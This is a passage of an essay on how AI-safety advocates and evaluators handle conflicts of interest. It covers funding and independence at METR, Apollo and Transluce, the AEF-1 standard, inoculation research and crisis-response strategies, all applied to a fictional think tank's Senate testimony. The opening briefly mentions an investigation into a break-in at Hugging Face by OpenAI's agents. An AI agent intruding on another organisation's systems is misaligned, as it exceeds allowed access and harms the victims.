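Two days later, *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reported that people had singled out METR staff for their ties to EA and to the companies they would be policing. One of the lead outside investigators of the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. METR's spokesperson replied that Christiano joined after the investigation had ended. That is relevant, but boards usually approach people well before appointing them, so it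 would have been better to say when Christiano and the foundation first discussed the role.

Friends in the EA movement might incline an evaluator to see danger, while friends or a spouse at an AI company might incline the same evaluator to go easy on the company. Nobody knows how strong either influence is, so readers can't assume that the two cancel out. A reader who wants to correct for METR's bias therefore has to guess its direction, and may do better to ask which of METR's friends would have liked each finding.

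METR's website describes a policy of reducing conflicts of interest where possible and disclosing the rest in its reports. METR accepts no funding from AI companies and can't accept donations from employees of the leading ones, but it does use "significant free tokens" from the companies, meaning free use of their models. It names more than a dozen of its funders without giving amounts. One of them is the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which mostly directs money from Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic. The funding paragraph on the website doesn't mention that connection.

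Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) requires evaluators to have expertise and to be independent, which includes holding no equity in the company and not depending on it financially or operationally. METR takes no money from Anthropic, and it meets the equity requirement if its staff hold none. Operational dependence is harder to rule out, because an evaluator working inside a company needs continued access from that company to do its work.

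The access has another drawback. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens by disclosing that Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information and used that right on most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR was right to disclose this, and it could still publish its main conclusions about risk. But because the redactions removed much of the evidence readers could have checked, they have to take METR's word for more, and its social ties matter more than they would if the report included all the evidence.

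### The evaluators' own standard

The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluation groups, has tried to settle some of these questions with a common standard called AEF-1. METR says on its *Careers* page that it contributed to the standard. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) searched the 19-page standard for loopholes and found many.

One item on the AEF-1 checklist is whether anyone working on an evaluation simultaneously works for the company or its direct competitors. An evaluator who left the company last month, or who has a job offer from it, can truthfully answer no. Bak-Coleman contrasts this with the journal PNAS, which treats any competing interest from the previous 48 months as relevant.

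Bak-Coleman's best example is METR's assessment of Anthropic. One of the evaluators was talking to Anthropic about a job at the time, but the checklist recorded "No" for simultaneous employment. He cites the disclosure section of METR's own report for the job talks, so METR had volunteered something the checklist didn't ask about. The example therefore supports criticism of the checklist more than criticism of METR's honesty. But disclosing the talks doesn't reduce an evaluator's incentive to please a company they hope will hire them.

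He describes other, similar gaps. The standard requires an evaluator to disclose a competitor's shareholding in it but doesn't expressly forbid a competitor from controlling the evaluator. It also lets donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. He points to Goodfire, an interpretability company that Anthropic invested in during 2025 and that OpenAI named as one of its embedded assessors in November 2026. He adds that the public announcements don't show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire.

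Bak-Coleman suggests borrowing from medicine, where journals and professional societies have dealt with industry money for decades. Under the rules of the American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology, a panelist with a tie to a competing product can join the discussion but can't vote on the recommendations it affects. A similar rule would suit a small field like AI evaluation. According to Curi, companies and safety officials say that AI research has always been close-knit and that former employees of the companies are well suited to evaluate their models. If so, barring everyone with a past in the industry would exclude much of the expertise, while a voting rule would only limit what those people decide.

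### Refusing payment

Disclosure is the usual remedy for conflicts of interest partly because it requires little of the person who has one. Loewenstein, Cain and Sah note in *The Limits of Transparency* that nearly every policy on such conflicts relies on disclosure. They also mention a stronger remedy, the rules that separated accounting firms' auditing from their consulting. Three AI evaluators have set different rules about money.

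| Evaluator | Money from AI companies | Money from those companies' employees | Staff with a conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Never accepted | Forbidden for the leading companies | Reduces the conflict where possible, discloses the rest |
| Transluce | Allowed if disclosed; none in 2025 | 38 percent of its 2025 revenue | At a minimum, recuses anyone with a significant financial interest |
| Apollo Research | Charges market rates for its work | Not covered in its published norms | Recuses anyone with a financial interest |

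Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy* splits the 38 percent into 6 percent from OpenAI employees and 32 percent from Anthropic employees, all of it unrestricted donations from their personal holdings. These figures are uncomfortable, but readers can learn more from them than from METR's longer list, which gives no amounts. Transluce would lose about a third of its income if Anthropic's employees stopped giving. The policy counts donors as employees only if they worked for the company when they gave, so the figure would omit a donor who had resigned a month earlier.

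Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) defends charging for evaluations on the grounds that older industries also pay their evaluators. Apollo refuses fees that depend on the result, as well as other grants and investments from the companies it evaluates. These rules remove the most direct incentive to report favorable results, but Apollo, like any auditor, still has an incentive to be hired again.

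Anthropic seems uneasy about paying its own evaluators. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company is paying the consulting firm Accenture to embed evaluators, but said when announcing this that pooled or government funding would be better. Pooled funding would help because no single company could punish an evaluator by withdrawing its fee.

An evaluator that refuses company money still depends on other funders. METR relies on donations, and some of the money in AI safety comes from people with shares in AI companies or strong views about the danger of AI. An evaluator that turns down a company may depend more heavily on a foundation that expects bad news. Several funders with different interests are probably better than one with a spotless reputation. METR's list, which includes the Pew Charitable Trusts and a British government institute,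 looks better in this respect than Fernhill's.

### Stepping aside or selling

Recusal works when a conflict affects only some of a group's work. The AI news outlet Transformer's *Editorial standards and ethics* bars a reporter whose spouse works for an AI company from covering that company, but lets the reporter cover its competitors or the industry with a disclosure. Transformer doesn't disclose friendships, which is understandable because AI reporters would have a great many to list, but SE Gyges faults METR for ties of that kind.

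The *Draft of a COI policy for the Long Term Future Fund*, a grantmaker in the EA movement, requires recusal for few conflicts and tries to compensate by disclosing nearly all of them. It still excludes fund members from decisions about anyone they have had a romantic relationship with in the past year. It's hard to be confident that disclosure makes up for so few recusals, because knowing about a conflict didn't protect the guessers in the coin experiment from it.

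Selling an asset removes a conflict more completely than recusal, and outsiders can check the sale. Some people who judge safety at AI companies hold shares that would fall if they recommended halting a model. One objection to asking them to give up the shares is that they would earn less than their colleagues and some would take other jobs. The company could pay them the difference in cash.

No experiment here tests whether listeners reward a speaker for selling shares. The closest evidence concerns climate researchers, whose critics point out how much they fly. *Statements about climate researchers' carbon footprints affect their credibility and the impact of their advice* (Attari, Krantz and Weber, 2016) reports two large online surveys in which each participant read one of 18 descriptions of a researcher who advised people to fly less, save energy at home and use public transportation.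 Participants found researchers with a large carbon footprint much less credible than those with a small one, and were less willing to follow their advice. This was true whether or not participants cared about climate change.

*Climate change communicators' carbon footprints affect their audience's policy support* (2019), by the same three researchers, found that a speaker's large carbon footprint also lowered support for the policies they recommended. But the damage to credibility was much smaller if the speaker had since reduced their footprint.

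These participants read short descriptions and reported what they intended to do, which is easier than doing it. A large footprint also isn't a conflict of interest. A scientist who flies a lot gains nothing by warning against flying, but listeners suspect that she doesn't believe her own advice. The studies therefore apply best when people doubt a speaker's sincerity, as they may with an employee who calls AI lethal and keeps building it. They are less encouraging for a speaker whom listeners consider sincere but blinkered. If Fernhill's director gave up every dollar of Larkspur's money, she would still hold the views she formed in her student EA group.

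Fernhill can fix some of its conflicts easily. Its policy lead owns $90,000 of shares in an AI company and is drafting a law that would apply to that company and all its rivals. Recusal would take her off her main job, so she should sell the shares. The statement should still mention them for a few years, with the date of the sale, because she formed her views while she owned them. She should also check for similar holdings. Coxon gave up his Anthropic equity, but this did less to settle questions about his motives than it might have, because he still held equity in OpenAI.

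The institute could also withdraw its application to Ana Marsh until Congress has voted on the audit law. That would cost it a possible $1 million, a third of its annual budget, which is a large sacrifice for twelve people. Giving up Larkspur's $1.8 million would be harder, because Fernhill would have to lay off more than half its staff. The director can look for other funders and aim to bring Larkspur's share of the budget below 60 percent, but for now she has to disclose the grant and accept that some senators will trust her less.

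## Preparing the audience for the attack

Fernhill has disclosed the Larkspur grant, but a critic can still tell the senators that the institute says whatever Larkspur wants to hear. The director could wait for the attack and then reply, or she could tell the senators beforehand what the critic will probably say and why it is wrong or only partly right. Psychologists call the second approach inoculation, by analogy with vaccines.

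In the asbestos trial, the expert's disclosure helped his credibility more than it helped his testimony. Experiments on inoculation usually measure whether people still believe a claim after someone has attacked it.

### A warning, a weak attack and an answer

The psychologist William McGuire developed inoculation theory in the early 1960s. He started with beliefs that hardly anyone questions, such as the belief that it's good to brush your teeth often. People are sure of these beliefs but have never had to defend them, so a good opposing argument can greatly weaken their confidence. McGuire proposed exposing people to a little of the opposing case, "strong enough to stimulate his defenses but not strong enough to overwhelm him", as Pfau (1987) quotes him in *Inoculation in Political Campaign Communication*.

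*Sixty Years Later* (Fransen, Mollen and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual steps in inoculation. The audience first has to feel some threat, meaning that people realize somebody could talk them out of what they believe. A speaker can warn them directly or surprise them with an objection. The speaker then states a few weak arguments against the belief and refutes them. The refutation supplies some answers, and McGuire thought the threat would motivate people to come up with more of their own. That would explain why people in his experiments also resisted arguments that the inoculation had never mentioned.

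Fernhill's director could do all of this in a few sentences: "You'll probably hear that we say whatever our main funder wants. Larkspur does campaign for AI regulation. But it doesn't see our accident reports before we publish them, and you can check every accident in the public record."

Lawyers often equate inoculation with stealing thunder. Stanchi reports that trial lawyers cite inoculation theory as scientific support for volunteering bad facts. But stealing thunder concedes a fact, while inoculation disputes the conclusions opponents will draw from it. If Coxon had said "Good Ventures gave me a scholarship in 2022", that would have been stealing thunder. If he had said "Some people will call this an orchestrated campaign, so here is everyone who knew about my posts in advance", that would have been inoculation. An inoculation is a refutational two-sided message with a warning added,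 so it has to answer the expected attack, whereas a bare admission worked for the driver in the vehicular homicide trial.

A speaker who warns of an attack on her motives without disclosing the conflict behind it can seem dishonest. Suppose a researcher who took a grant from a wealthy donor warns her audience that "critics will try to tie us to wealthy donors". She has made a true claim sound like a smear, and when the grant comes out, it will look as though she tried to hide it.

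### How much protection to expect

Fransen and colleagues repeated McGuire's first experiment with 679 students in the Netherlands. They used two beliefs, that antibiotics have been of great importance to mankind and that it is important to invest in education. Some students read essays that raised objections to the beliefs and answered them, some read essays that only supported the beliefs, and others read nothing. Two to seven days later, all the students read strong attacks on both beliefs. The table shows how firmly they believed the two statements on average, on a scale from 1 to 15.

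| What students read beforehand | Belief before the attack | Belief after the attack | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 13.1 | 10.9 | 2.2 |
| Supporting arguments only | 13.4 | 11.0 | 2.4 |
| Objections with answers | 12.9 | 11.5 | 1.4 |

Inoculation prevented a little over a third of the damage the attack did to belief. Supporting arguments raised belief for a few days, but the attack erased that gain, so a group that only repeats its best reasons for worrying about AI may not be preparing its audience for critics. The benefit of inoculation differed by topic. Inoculated students' belief fell by 1.7 points on education, against 3.0 for students who had read nothing. On antibiotics the drops were 1.1 and 1.4, which is not a reliable difference. Fransen and colleagues suggest that the antibiotics essays, which were more than 60 years old, may have seemed out of date.

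A meta-analysis by Banas and Rains (2010) found a similar average gain over no preparation. Fransen and colleagues report its results as an effect size called f. Doubling f gives the difference between two groups in standard deviations. Inoculation beat no treatment by about 0.43 standard deviations and beat supporting arguments by about 0.22. If attitudes follow a bell curve, a gap of 0.43 means that about two thirds of inoculated people resist an attack better than the average unprepared person. That is a useful gain, but many inoculated people will still change their minds.

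Banas and Rains also compared delays between the inoculation and the attack. Protection was about as strong after several days as immediately afterward, but weaker after two weeks.

### A Senate race in South Dakota

Most early inoculation experiments took place in laboratories and used beliefs that few people disputed. In October 1986, Pfau tested inoculation on voters during the US Senate campaign between the Republican incumbent, James Abdnor, and his Democratic challenger, Tom Daschle. Pfau did the study for his dissertation and published an article on it with Michael Burgoon in 1988.

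Interviewers went to homes in the Sioux Falls area with a printed message defending the voter's preferred candidate. It opened with a warning that potentially persuasive attacks were coming. Some messages then rebutted the particular attack that Pfau had prepared, while others covered the same topic without rebutting it. One to three weeks later, a different interviewer, claiming to represent a different organization, brought an attack from the other side. In all, 341 people read both messages, and another 392 read only the attack.

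Pfau found that voters who hadn't read an inoculation message put their chance of voting for the candidate who made the attack at 19 out of 100 on average, compared with 13 for inoculated voters. Inoculation messages that didn't rebut the attack worked about as well as those that did, which is encouraging for a speaker who can't predict exactly what critics will say.

Pfau calculated that inoculation explained only 3 percent of the variation in attitudes toward the attacker and 1 percent of the variation in voting intentions. The gaps between inoculated voters and others were roughly 0.4 and 0.27 standard deviations, similar to those in the laboratory studies. Some of the difference may come from who took part, since inoculated voters had to agree to two interviews and about a third of those who gave the first never completed the second.

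The protection also faded.

| When the voter read the inoculation | Attitude toward the attacker | Chance of voting for the attacker, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 3.91 | 19.0 |
| One week before the attack | 3.12 | 10.0 |
| Two weeks before | 3.39 | 13.6 |
| Three weeks before | 3.60 | 14.8 |

After a week, inoculated voters rated the attacker 0.79 points lower than unprepared voters. After three weeks the gap was 0.31, so about 60 percent of the protection had gone. The rise in voting intentions could be due to chance. The campaign was also intensifying as election day approached, which may have influenced voters for other reasons.

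Inoculation protected about equally well against attacks on a candidate's positions and attacks on a candidate's character, which are more like attacks on someone's motives. Pfau had expected character attacks to do more damage, but attacks on positions did more. He thinks this is because voters judge character early and had made up their minds about the two well-known politicians by October. A researcher the audience has only just heard of is in a weaker position. Barnes and colleagues' invented scientists were also unknown to their readers, and a conflict of interest did as much damage as a flawed study.

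The voters Pfau studied already supported the candidate under attack, and Fransen and colleagues kept only students who thought both statements at least probably true. So the experiments show that inoculation can help people keep a view, but not that it wins over anyone who already distrusts the speaker. Fernhill's director should prepare the senators and aides who lean her way and expect less from the rest.

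A reminder may slow the fading of an inoculation's effect. Faunalytics' *Memory Boosters Help Misinformation Inoculation Last Longer* summarizes several studies in which some people received a booster message after the inoculation. In the study that used videos, a booster designed to help people remember the lesson preserved the whole effect for 30 days. Boosters for texts and for a game were not reliably better than no booster. People who remembered the inoculation better also resisted misinformation better, so a short, memorable message is probably more useful than a thorough one that people forget.

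### Attacks on climate scientists

Climate research is a closer parallel, since critics have long accused climate scientists of bias. In *Psychological inoculation strategies to fight climate disinformation across 12 countries*, Spampatti, Hahnel and colleagues (2023) tested six short inoculations on 6,816 people. One, about trust in scientists, warned of misleading information and then told readers that scientists on the UN's climate panel are highly expert, open to review and drawn from many countries. Participants then read 20 real tweets that spread climate disinformation.

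The tweets made people's feelings about climate action more negative by 0.33 standard deviations and lowered their belief in climate change by 0.16. The inoculations, including the one about trust, gave almost no protection, although people who read the trust inoculation reported slightly more motivation to resist persuasion.

That message left out part of McGuire's method. It praised the scientists but never stated or refuted an accusation against them, such as that they exaggerate to win grants. The supporting essays that failed to protect Fransen and colleagues' students omitted this too. The message may also have been too short, since a single paragraph had to counter 20 tweets, while Pfau's voters read one message of about 240 words and one attack of about the same length. Both explanations are guesses, and the study is still a strong reason not to expect much from a paragraph about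 how trustworthy experts are.

*Neutralizing misinformation through inoculation* (2017), an earlier climate experiment, instead tested warning people about a misleading technique. The technique was "fake experts", in which campaigners present people without relevant expertise as proof that scientists disagree. Some participants read an explanation of the technique before seeing misinformation that used it, some saw only the misinformation, and others read only the explanation or nothing. Explaining the technique beforehand reduced its influence.

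AI safety groups should be careful about borrowing that approach. Spampatti and colleagues say that 97 to 99 percent of climate scientists agree that humans are causing climate change, but AI researchers agree on much less. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award for deep learning, isn't worried that AI will cause human extinction. Critics who quote him are quoting a real expert, who also runs a $3 billion AI company. An inoculation that called him a fake expert would be false, and a senator who looked him up would have reason to doubt the rest of it.

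### The charge that AI warnings serve company profits

People who warn about AI are most likely to be accused of repeating a story that AI companies made up. Alexander wrote the fullest reply in October 2026, calling every version of this accusation "clearly false" for three reasons: experts outside the companies share the worry, company leaders voiced it before they had companies, and a plot like this would be "incredibly dumb". Anyone who uses these arguments in an inoculation should know which of them would hold up against a good critic.

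The evidence about outside experts is the strongest. In the 2024 survey that Alexander cites, 72 percent of the researchers wanted AI safety research to get more priority. They were chosen because they had presented papers at large AI conferences, not for their opinions, so the survey is better evidence than a list of famous worriers, who may know each other and share funders.

The survey still doesn't support everything Alexander uses it for. His heading says that unaffiliated experts are "just as concerned" as those inside companies, but he gives only one figure for both groups combined. Researchers who worry about AI may also have been more willing to answer, so the response rate matters. Academics have some stake too, because a technology that might end the world attracts grants and students. But none of this makes it plausible that companies planted the worry in hundreds of academics.

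The individual cases vary more. Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of deep learning, left Google in 2023 to warn about AI and put the chance that it destroys humanity between 10 and 50 percent. Alexander says that neither Hinton nor Yoshua Bengio, the third winner of the same Turing Award, was affiliated with a major AI company. That is an odd description of Hinton, who had just left Google. Daniel Kokotajlo is a better example. He quit OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a clause against criticizing the company, although this could have cost him $2 million in shares. Alexander also lists Paul Christiano, who left OpenAI in 2021. A critic would certainly mention Christiano's new seat on the OpenAI foundation's board, though it doesn't make his earlier warnings less sincere.

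Alexander's first example of a company leader is Amodei. A 62-page record of a discussion dated October 27, 2013 shows Amodei debating the dangers of superintelligence with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent early voice on the subject. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed then, and Amodei didn't work in tech. In 2017, while working at OpenAI, he said on a podcast that he hoped AI organizations could learn to cooperate on safety.

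The 2013 date disproves the claim that Amodei invented the danger to sell Anthropic's products. It is much weaker evidence about why Anthropic talks about the danger now, since a person can believe something for 13 years and talk about it more once that becomes profitable. The early belief may even explain why Anthropic exists. Someone who thought in 2013 that AI would become immensely powerful had an unusually good reason to start an AI company later, and also has a reason to believe that the world is safer if his own company stays ahead.

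Alexander quotes a New Yorker story about Page Hedley, whom Amodei had hired as a policy and ethics adviser. Hedley proposed a coalition of AI labs to head off an arms race, and he recalled that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, kept returning to how the company could raise more money. The story is hard to reconcile with a single plot in which everyone agreed to use fear for profit, but it's also testimony from inside a leading AI company that commercial motives prevailed in at least some of the arguments about safety.

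The argument that a plot would be foolish is the weakest of the three. It partly answers the idea that fear is good advertising, because a company that calls its product potentially lethal invites lawsuits, bans and nervous customers. But companies do make foolish plans, and some versions of the plot wouldn't be foolish. Suppose a law requires an audit that costs $2 million a year (an invented figure). A company with $20 billion in revenue would spend 0.01 percent of it on the audit, while a startup with $10 million would spend 20 percent. The large company could reasonably support that law even if it disliked audits.

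| Suspicion | What answers it | What Alexander's arguments leave untouched |
|---|---|---|
| Companies made up the danger | Warnings from 2013; worry among academics | Very little |
| Companies play up the danger to impress customers | Fear also brings lawsuits and regulation | A company may repeat a sincere warning more often because it helps sales |
| Companies want to distract people from present harms | The warnings are older than the present harms | A real danger can still draw attention away from other harms |
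| Companies want rules that shut out rivals | Hardly anything | Only the text of the proposed rule can settle this |
| Leaders believe in the danger, and the belief also pays | Nothing | Sincerity doesn't show that their judgment is sound |

The most common motive in any industry is probably sincere belief that is also profitable, and Alexander's title, *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, doesn't rule it out. A listener who suspects this motive should discount companies' recommendations more than their fears. The listener can believe that Amodei is sincerely frightened and still check a bill Anthropic supports for clauses that would benefit the company.

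### Spreading an accusation nobody had heard

A speaker has to repeat the accusation to inoculate people against it. Stanchi similarly points out that lawyers risk raising something that might never have come out. Fransen and colleagues' results give a rough idea of the size of this drawback. Before the attack, inoculated students believed the statements slightly less than students who had read nothing, by 0.22 points, but after the attack they believed them more, by 0.60.

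As with disclosure, whether inoculation helps depends on how likely the audience is to hear the attack anyway. If that probability is p, these numbers give an expected gain of 0.60 × p and an expected loss of 0.22 × (1 − p). The two are equal when p is about 27 percent, so inoculation helps on balance only if p is higher than that.

The threshold is rough. The loss of 0.22 could be due to chance, in which case inoculation would barely weaken belief. But the true loss could also be larger, because Fransen and colleagues measured belief only after the students had read the essays and then dropped anyone who scored below 10. If the objections had pushed some students below that score, the results would not include them.

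By autumn 2026, senators who work on AI had almost certainly heard the claim that AI warnings are a corporate plot, so Fernhill's director loses little by raising it. But the rumor that an AI company pays Fernhill seems to come from a single post, so denying it at the hearing would introduce it to senators who had never seen it.

### Teaching people to distrust everyone

An audience that has learned to expect dishonest attacks may start to see them where there are none. Biddlestone, Roozenbeek and colleagues (2025), in *Tune in to the prebunking network!*, tested six short videos about manipulation and bad reasoning, three in each of two studies with about 1,600 participants. Afterward, participants rated how manipulative social media posts were. All six videos made people better at spotting posts that used the manipulation or bad reasoning described. But one, about people who "move the goalposts"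 by demanding new evidence once they have been answered, also seemed to make viewers more suspicious of posts that did nothing wrong. Only two of the six improved people's ability to tell bad posts from good ones.

The meta-analysis *Psychological Inoculation for Credibility Assessment, Sharing Intention, and Discernment of Misinformation* is more reassuring. It found that on health topics, inoculation made false information less credible (by 0.28 standard deviations) without making true information more or less credible.

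The danger is greater with attacks on motives, because many of them are partly right. If Fernhill told senators that "critics will try to distract you by asking who pays us", it would train them to ignore a good question. Those senators would then be worse at judging, for example, METR's ties to AI companies or a future lobbyist's ties. Fernhill would do better to give them a test they can apply to everyone, including Fernhill. They would find out who pays the speaker, then look for the parts of the argument that don't depend on the speaker's word.

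Inoculation works whether or not the belief it protects is true. A tobacco company could use McGuire's steps to make smokers resist their doctors' warnings. A critic who says that Fernhill would profit from its own audit law is correct, and a senator who has learned to dismiss this is less informed than one who hasn't. The director should therefore state the accusation in a form that the critic would accept as fair, and answer only the part she can answer. A straw man would also leave her audience unprepared for the stronger version.

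### Answering an attack on motives with another one

The easiest refutation is to say the critics are paid too. Johnston did something like this in arguing that much of the September backlash came from accounts with industry links. Barnes and colleagues' results suggest that this would probably work, because a conflict of interest should damage an unfamiliar critic just as it damages a scientist.

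Questioning a critic's motives is fair when the critic is asking for trust or claiming to speak for many people. If a crowd of accounts seems to show that the public has turned against AI safety, it matters whether a few organizations are behind them. But questioning motives doesn't answer a critic whose evidence anyone can check. SE Gyges relied on METR's own disclosure, so an attack on SE Gyges's motives would not have changed the facts about METR's social ties.

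Attacking critics over their funding is also a bad tactic for a group like Fernhill. Once the argument is about whose funders are worse, senators will be thinking about Larkspur's $1.8 million. And a speaker who has dismissed critics because of their funding has no good reply when they do the same to her.

### What Fernhill's director could say

Here is a version for the opening of her testimony, with an invented spending limit in the law she is proposing:

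> You'll hear that warnings about AI are a way for big companies to advertise their products and keep small rivals out. That's a reasonable suspicion, and our main funder owns shares in one of those companies. But in a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, over half saw at least a 10 percent chance of human extinction or something comparably bad. Section 3 of the bill also exempts small rivals from the audits, which would apply only to companies that spend more than $500 million a year on computing.

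She states the accusation before answering it, and she uses the survey only against the claim that companies made the danger up. Her answer on small rivals is in the bill, where senators can read it. She leaves out any remark about who funds the critics, and she leaves out Amodei's 2013 debate because citing it would defend Anthropic's sincerity, which isn't her job. She concedes the foundation's shares without explaining them away. She should still disclose her own stake in the audits just before the recommendation.

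The timing should depend on how quickly protection fades. *Efficacy of inoculation strategies in promoting resistance to political attack messages*, a study of direct mail in the 1988 presidential campaign, found signs that an inoculation sent before an attack worked better than a rebuttal. So she could send this paragraph to friendly and undecided offices about a week before the hearing, when critics are likely to start calling, and repeat it in her testimony as a booster. If the vote slips by two months, she should send it again, because most of the senators will have forgotten it by then.

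## Answering after a critic has spoken first

Fernhill's statement left out a fairly important item, the publicity firm that books its director's interviews and also works for three similar groups. Suppose a columnist reports this on the morning of the hearing and calls Fernhill's warnings a coordinated campaign. The director can no longer disclose it first. She can deny the charge, explain it, apologize or say nothing, and researchers disagree about which works best. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what the critic accuses the speaker of.

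### Five ways to answer

Benoit (1997) explains in *Image repair discourse and crisis communication* that an accusation damages a reputation only if the audience believes that the accused is responsible for an act and that the act was offensive. Benoit sorts the possible answers into five strategies.

| Strategy | What the accused argues | AI example |
|---|---|---|
| Denial | It didn't happen, or somebody else did it | "No AI company funds our research." |
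| Evading responsibility | Someone provoked us, we had no control, it was an accident, or we meant well | "Our contract didn't let us name the sponsor." |
| Reducing offensiveness | It was less bad than it sounds | "The company paid for two plane tickets, not for our report." |
| Corrective action | We are repairing the damage or preventing a repeat | "From today we'll publish every grant with its amount." |
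| Admission with apology | We did it, it was wrong, and we're sorry | "We should have told you who paid for this forecast, and we apologize." |

Reducing offensiveness is the broadest of these strategies. It includes praising one's own record, playing down the harm, comparing the act with something worse, appealing to a higher purpose, compensating the victims and attacking the accuser. The philosopher Peter Singer, whose work helped to inspire effective altruism, used several of these tactics against the Trump administration in *The critics of the effective altruism movement don’t understand it* (2026). He pointed to the $1.4 billion that donors have given to charities expected to save over 340,000 lives, and to the deaths caused by the administration's cuts to foreign aid. Both points may be true, but neither helps a skeptical reader judge whether a few donors have given AI warnings more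 prominence than the evidence justifies.

*Prescribing versus describing* reports the first experiment to test all five strategies against each other. Consumers thought best of a company that reduced the offensiveness of the event. But the crisis was over a harmful product, and it's easier to show that harm was limited than that dishonesty was. Benoit warns that playing down a serious problem can backfire. After the Exxon Valdez oil spill, an Exxon official said the company had counted just 300 dead birds, when Alaska had collected tens of thousands.

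Benoit advises anyone at fault to admit it immediately, because a false denial damages credibility if the truth comes out. Corrective action can help the innocent too. The makers of Tylenol denied responsibility for the deaths from poisoned capsules and introduced tamper-resistant packaging. If a critic falsely accuses an AI group of taking company money, the group could likewise deny it and publish its accounts.

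A group can ignore a charge that its audience doesn't care about, unless critics repeat it so often that people begin to care.

### Matching the answer to the blame

The best-known rule for choosing among these answers comes from Timothy Coombs, who studies crisis communication. Claeys (2012) explains and tests it in *The Impact of the Content and Timing of Organizational Crisis Communication*. The more responsibility people assign to an organization for a crisis, the more responsibility its answer should accept. If people see the organization as a victim, for example of a false rumor, it can simply deny the charge. If they think it could have prevented the crisis, it should apologize or compensate those it harmed. If the threat to its reputation is mild, it only needs to give the facts.

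So Fernhill should deny the rumor that an AI company funds it and mention the $2,400 workshop payment. If Fernhill had hidden Larkspur's grant and a reporter had found out, it should apologize.

The rule needs care when the accusation concerns funding. Taking a grant is always deliberate, so a group that applied the rule mechanically would end up apologizing for having a funder. Although the group is responsible for both taking the grant and not mentioning it, it makes more sense to apologize only for not mentioning it.

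In Claeys's experiments, matching the answer to the crisis mattered most to people who felt closely involved, and it mattered more when the organization argued rationally than when it appealed to emotion. That suggests a committee's staff will notice a badly chosen answer more than casual headline readers will.

### Apology or denial

Crisis researchers have generally favored apology, but Fuoli notes in *Denial outperforms apology* that experiments on trust between individuals have often found denial more effective. The experiments in *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion* (Kim, Ferrin and colleagues, 2004) help explain why.

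In the first experiment, 200 students played managers hiring a senior tax accountant. They watched a video in which a recruiter told the applicant that, according to people at her last firm, she had filed a return understating a client's income. Some students heard that she hadn't known the tax rules well enough, a charge against her competence, while others heard that she had done it on purpose, a charge against her integrity. She then either apologized and said it wouldn't happen again, or denied it and blamed office politics.

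The second experiment, with 444 students, added a ruling by the state accountancy board that she was guilty or innocent. The table shows the students' average ratings, on a scale from 1 to 7, of her integrity and of how likely they were to hire her.

| Charge and answer | Integrity: no ruling | Integrity: guilty | Integrity: innocent | Hiring: no ruling | Hiring: guilty | Hiring: innocent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
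| Competence, apology | 5.32 | 4.60 | 5.34 | 4.56 | 4.21 | 5.20 |
| Competence, denial | 4.27 | 2.62 | 5.07 | 4.22 | 2.85 | 5.31 |
| Integrity, apology | 2.73 | 2.63 | 3.39 | 3.57 | 4.07 | 4.38 |
| Integrity, denial | 4.39 | 2.72 | 5.30 | 4.45 | 2.82 | 5.67 |

When there was no ruling on whether the charge was true, apologizing worked better against a charge of incompetence, and denial worked better against a charge of dishonesty. Kim and colleagues' explanation is that competent people sometimes make mistakes, so admitting one does little harm and a promise to do better sounds believable. But people assume that only a dishonest person cheats, so admitting to cheating even once convinces them that the person is dishonest.

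An attack on someone's motives is usually a charge against their integrity. A critic who says that a researcher warns of catastrophe because a funder pays for it is calling the researcher insincere. If the charge is false, the experiment supports denying it clearly. Apologizing to end the argument would be a mistake, because an applicant who apologized for cheating and then turned out to be innocent scored 1.91 points lower on integrity than one who had denied it. Ferrin and colleagues found in 2007 that refusing to confirm or deny was also a poor answer to an integrity charge.

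Kim and colleagues didn't test charges of knowledge bias, meaning that the speaker is sincere but has a narrow view, and these don't fit either of their categories. Flatly denying such a charge seems unwise, since nobody can be sure they have no blind spots.

### When the denial turns out to be false

A false denial was the worst answer for getting hired. Among applicants found guilty of cheating, those who had denied it scored 2.82 on hiring, compared with 4.07 for those who had apologized. But students rated the two groups' integrity about the same, at 2.72 for those who had denied cheating and 2.63 for those who had apologized.

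Kim and colleagues worry that this rewards lying. Combining the two experiments gives a rough idea of when it would. Suppose a guilty applicant cares only about getting the job, and q is the chance that the board finds her guilty. A denial gives her an average score of 4.45 × (1 − q) + 2.82 × q, and an apology gives her 3.57 × (1 − q) + 4.07 × q. She would do better to lie if q is below about 41 percent.

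Speakers who warn the public shouldn't use that threshold, because a false denial misleads the people they claim to inform. The applicant also faced only one investigation, while a public speaker's opponents may keep searching for years.

Lying also hurt applicants' perceived integrity when the charge was about competence. Guilty applicants who had apologized for not knowing the tax rules scored 4.60 on integrity, while those who had denied it scored 2.62, as low as those who had admitted cheating. A forecaster who denies a mistake in an old forecast runs the same risk. The mistake might have lowered people's respect for the forecaster's skill, but the denial also raises doubts about the forecaster's honesty.

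The participants were students judging a stranger on video, and the applicant could only accept or reject the whole charge. Fernhill does take Larkspur's money, but it denies that Larkspur decides what it says. The sensible answer is to confirm the funding and deny the control, though Kim and colleagues didn't test that combination.

The evidence is less clear for organizations. *Communication after an integrity-based trust violation* reports an experiment with 368 participants that compared an apology, an excuse and a refusal to accept blame after an ethical failure. People found the apology more credible than the other responses, which helped restore trust, but it also reduced trust in another way, presumably because it accepts the blame.

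### Whether the wording matters after going first

Claeys and Cauberghe (2012), in *Crisis response and crisis timing strategies, two sides of the same coin*, tested whether an organization that reveals a crisis first still needs to apologize. They had 137 Dutch-speaking Belgians read about fraud at a fictional computer hardware company. Either the company or the public prosecutor revealed the fraud, and the company then either gave only the facts or also apologized.

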